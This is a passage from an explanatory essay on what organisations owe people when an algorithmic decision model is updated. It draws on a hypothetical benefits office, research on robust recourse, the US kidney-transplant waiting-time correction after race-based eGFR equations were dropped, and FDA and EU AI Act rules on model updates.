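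The first reply is less convincing in the benefits office's case. A caseworker who has left can't answer questions, but the office can run a stored copy of version 1 on as many altered files as it likes to see which facts change the answer. The scale of the change is a better reason for concern, because an update affects every file starting the same day, while a caseworker who changes her mind affects only her own.

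### Advice that an update makes worthless

A refused applicant may also rely on what an organisation tells her to do next. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the steps that would turn a refusal into an approval. In an example that Hatherley quotes, a bank refuses a loan to somebody who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved her at £45,000. Suppose she takes a second job and returns a year later earning £45,000, but the bank has updated its model, which now approves people like her only if they earn at least £47,000. The bank refuses her again, even though she did what it had told her would be enough.

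Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed giving advice that would survive such an update. Ordinary recourse looks for the cheapest change that the current model would accept. Their method looks for a change x′ to the applicant's details x that minimises

worst-case loss(x′) + λ × cost(x, x′)

The loss is high when a model would reject x′, and the worst case is the highest loss among all models within a chosen distance of the current one. The weight λ sets how much the applicant's effort counts. If the bank expected updates to move the required income by up to £3,000, it would advise her to reach £48,000.

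For this protection, the applicant has to earn another £3,000 even if the bank never updates its model. It also works only if the new model stays within the chosen distance. Black, Wang and Fredrikson found in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) that advice based on deep neural networks often failed after a developer retrained the network from a different random start. Asking people to make larger changes did not reliably prevent this.

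The bank could instead honour its advice for a fixed period, such as a year, even if it changes models in that time. That puts the burden on the bank, which chooses when to update. The borrower has a strong claim to this because the bank told her the condition and she took a second job to meet it. Somebody who guessed from online forums what version 1 would accept has a much weaker claim. If the bank fears that a recession will make £45,000 insufficient, it can put an expiry date on its advice.

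The benefits office has less freedom because it can't promise money to people the rules exclude. But it can keep its word about what evidence it will accept. If it told a self-employed designer in April that a year of bank statements would prove her income, it shouldn't refuse her in May because version 2 performs better with two years' worth.

### Kidney transplants: correcting the queue backwards

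American transplant hospitals have already had to correct the effects of an old formula on a large scale. The formula was a fixed equation, not a trained model, but replacing it raised the same question of what to do for people it had disadvantaged.

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. Two widely used equations multiplied the estimate by 1.159 or 1.210 if the patient was Black, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The Associated Press's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the adjustment to 1999 and to studies with small numbers of Black patients.

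The adjustment mattered because patients who aren't yet on dialysis start to collect waiting time, which raises their priority for a kidney, only when their eGFR falls to 20 or below. For example, multiplying by 1.159 raised a Black patient's eGFR from 18 to 20.9, so they could not start to collect waiting time when a white patient with an eGFR of 18 could. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner if the equation left out race.

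The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, banned the race-based equations on 27 July 2022. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the change applied to new registrations but not to Black patients already on the list, who kept the start dates the old equations had given them.

The network's board voted unanimously that December to correct those dates, and the policy took effect on 5 January 2023. UNOS, the nonprofit that administers the transplant network, describes the requirements in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to search their lists for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral equation, and to apply for the missing time on their behalf. They had to write to every kidney candidate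 before the search, and again afterwards to say whether the candidate qualified. Hospitals must still check newly registered patients, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, found that 13,528 patients across the network received extra waiting time in the first year. The median credit was 1.7 years and the largest was 21. All 230 active kidney programmes confirmed that they had completed the search. By then, 2,709 of the patients had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 158 from a living one, about 21% in total. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a credit, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney.

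Extra waiting time doesn't increase the supply of kidneys, so each person who moves up the queue passes somebody else. Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effect on 181,314 candidates, according to HCPLive. When the policy began, transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0), and the rate then declined slowly. The change for other candidates was not statistically significant, with an interval from 1.8 fewer to 0.7 more transplants per 1,000 listings.

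A commentary quoted by the Associated Press took this to suggest that the policy hadn't harmed patients of other races. The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by about 2.2 to 1. If every additional transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for another candidate, the others would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings (5.3 ÷ 2.2), assuming both groups had similar numbers of listings per person. The interval excludes a loss that large but not a smaller one. The total number of transplants was also growing, which could have hidden some displacement.

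Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) found similar results among 166,099 candidates in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. After adjusting for differences in health and background, they found that deceased-donor transplants had become more frequent for Black candidates but not for others. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between the groups.

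Any candidates who did wait longer have only a limited complaint. They had been ahead of the credited patients because the old equations delayed those patients, so the correction removed an advantage they weren't due. But they had done nothing wrong and may have planned around their place in the queue, which is a reason to tell them about the change, as the network required.

The correction missed many of the people the old equations had harmed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for a credit.

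| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a credit | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

A credit could also come too late. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported on a lawsuit by a man who learned that he was due four years of waiting time after three hospitals had taken him off their lists because they considered him too ill for a transplant. *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024) cites a Reuters count of at least ten lawsuits over the old calculation.

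CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide received a credit in the year after the policy began. Some of the rest had never qualified for one, but Khazanchi told the Associated Press that some hospitals may have lacked the resources to search old records, which were often held by other health systems.

### Remedies for the benefits office

The benefits office could choose among several remedies, which help different people. The table uses the office's 1,000 applications from April and 1,000 identical ones from May.

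| Remedy | Whom it helps | Whom it doesn't help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff, and applicants who can still act | People whom the office has already refused | Writing and testing the notice |
| Version 1 for applications already begun | 30 eligible people whom version 2 would refuse | 60 eligible people whom only version 2 would approve | Running both versions |
| Human review of changed decisions | Up to 30 eligible people whom version 2 would refuse | People whom both versions wrongly refuse | Running both versions, and 130 reviews |
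| Re-deciding past refusals | 60 eligible people whom version 1 refused | People whom both versions wrongly refuse | Back payments and checks |
| Leaving past approvals alone | 30 eligible people whom version 2 would refuse | People whom version 1 refused | Payments to 30 ineligible people |

Advance notice is easy to give, and of the remedies for staff, Bansal and colleagues' experiment supports it most clearly. A useful notice would tell caseworkers which kinds of file version 1 got right and version 2 gets wrong. Applicants benefit less from notice, because they can't know which version would favour them. If the office published enough detail for them to work it out, ineligible people could hurry to apply before the update.

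Keeping version 1 for applications already begun would be a poor choice here, even though it seems a fair way to protect expectations. For every 1,000 people waiting for a decision, version 1 would make 50 more mistakes than version 2. Most applicants don't know that the office uses a particular version, let alone rely on it. Keeping version 1 makes more sense for someone who has received specific advice from the office. As with selective fallback, this is possible only until the vendor retires the old version.

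Human review costs more but can correct mistakes in both directions. The office would run both versions on each new file and send the 130 disagreements to a caseworker. If r is the share that she decides correctly, the office would make

60 + 130 × (1 − r)

mistakes, where the 60 are the files that both versions get wrong. With r at 90%, that is 73 mistakes instead of version 2's 100. Review is worse than simply using version 2 if r is below about 69%, because version 2 is right in 90 of the 130 disagreements.

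An office that can't review all 130 files should start with the 60 that version 1 would approve and version 2 would refuse. Version 2 is right on only half of these, so even a moderately good caseworker would improve on it. Version 2 is right on 60 of the 70 files that only it would approve, so a caseworker would have to be right more than 86% of the time to do better. Hatherley warns that users may assume the newest version must be the better one. The office could reduce this risk by showing caseworkers both answers without revealing which version gave which.

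Re-deciding past refusals would do the most for people harmed by version 1. The office could run version 2 on the files it refused in April and have a caseworker check the 70 that version 2 would approve before paying anyone. The 60 eligible people among them were due the money in April, so the office owes them back payments as well as a new decision. The courts' distinction between final and pending cases would exclude those who missed the appeal deadline, but the office knows who they are and can reopen their cases more easily than a court can hold a new trial.

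The transplant policy required hospitals to search for affected patients, so people who had never heard of the old equations could still benefit. The benefits office needs to search for affected applicants too, because waiting for complaints would mainly help those who already suspected a mistake. It also needs to keep its old files, since a missing record was the most common reason patients in the single-centre study did not receive a credit.

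Leaving past approvals alone protects a different group. If the office automatically stopped paying everyone version 2 would refuse, it would wrongly cut off 30 eligible people, some of whom may have taken on care work because of the benefit. The office could instead have a caseworker decide at each recipient's next regular review. Until then it would keep paying 30 ineligible people, which is a real cost, but those people had no reason to know that their approval was a mistake.

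By re-deciding refusals but leaving approvals alone, the office favours applicants over public funds. Its test results partly justify this, because version 2 is right much more often when it reverses a refusal than when it reverses an approval. If the results were different, the office might have to reconsider.

The hardship fund owes less to people whom version 1 refused, because its criteria allowed either answer. Paying an earlier applicant may also mean refusing a later one, just as moving one patient up the transplant queue moves others down. The transplant network could justify moving patients up because the old equations had wrongly held them back. The fund doesn't have that justification for reopening cases only because the new version would decide them differently. It still owes new applicants a clear statement of its current criteria, and it should keep any promise it made under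 the old version.

### What regulators require before an update

Regulators mostly ask whether an updated system is still safe and accurate overall. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will carry out and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission for each one. An update outside the plan may need a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

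A plan can include limits on how far accuracy may fall, overall and for particular groups of patients. But the FDA's guidance doesn't set a maximum negative flip rate or entitle a patient to the answer the previous version would have given. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, note that few authorised AI devices have any reported retraining after release.

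Researchers have proposed closer monitoring and tested it on models that predict dangerous blood sugar levels in young people with diabetes. They tracked how often each patient's prediction changed as they retrained the models, and classed a patient's predictions as unstable if more than 20% of the updates changed the result. Retraining on only the newest data produced less stable predictions and larger differences between social groups than retraining on all past data. A regulator could ask the makers of such models for figures like these.

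The European Union's AI Act classes most credit-scoring systems as high-risk, along with systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to assess whether its system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count.

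A benefits office in an EU country could therefore switch from version 1 to version 2 without a new assessment if the provider had planned for the update, even though 130 decisions in 1,000 would change. The Act also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't require them to make the same decision for the same form. People seriously affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of its role and the main reasons for the decision, but the Act doesn't specifically require a comparison with the previous version.

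Neither set of rules would give the woman refused in May a right to version 1's approval or require the office to reopen April's refusals. The transplant network's ban on race-based equations didn't reopen earlier cases either, and patients already in the queue waited another five months for a separate policy that reopened theirs.
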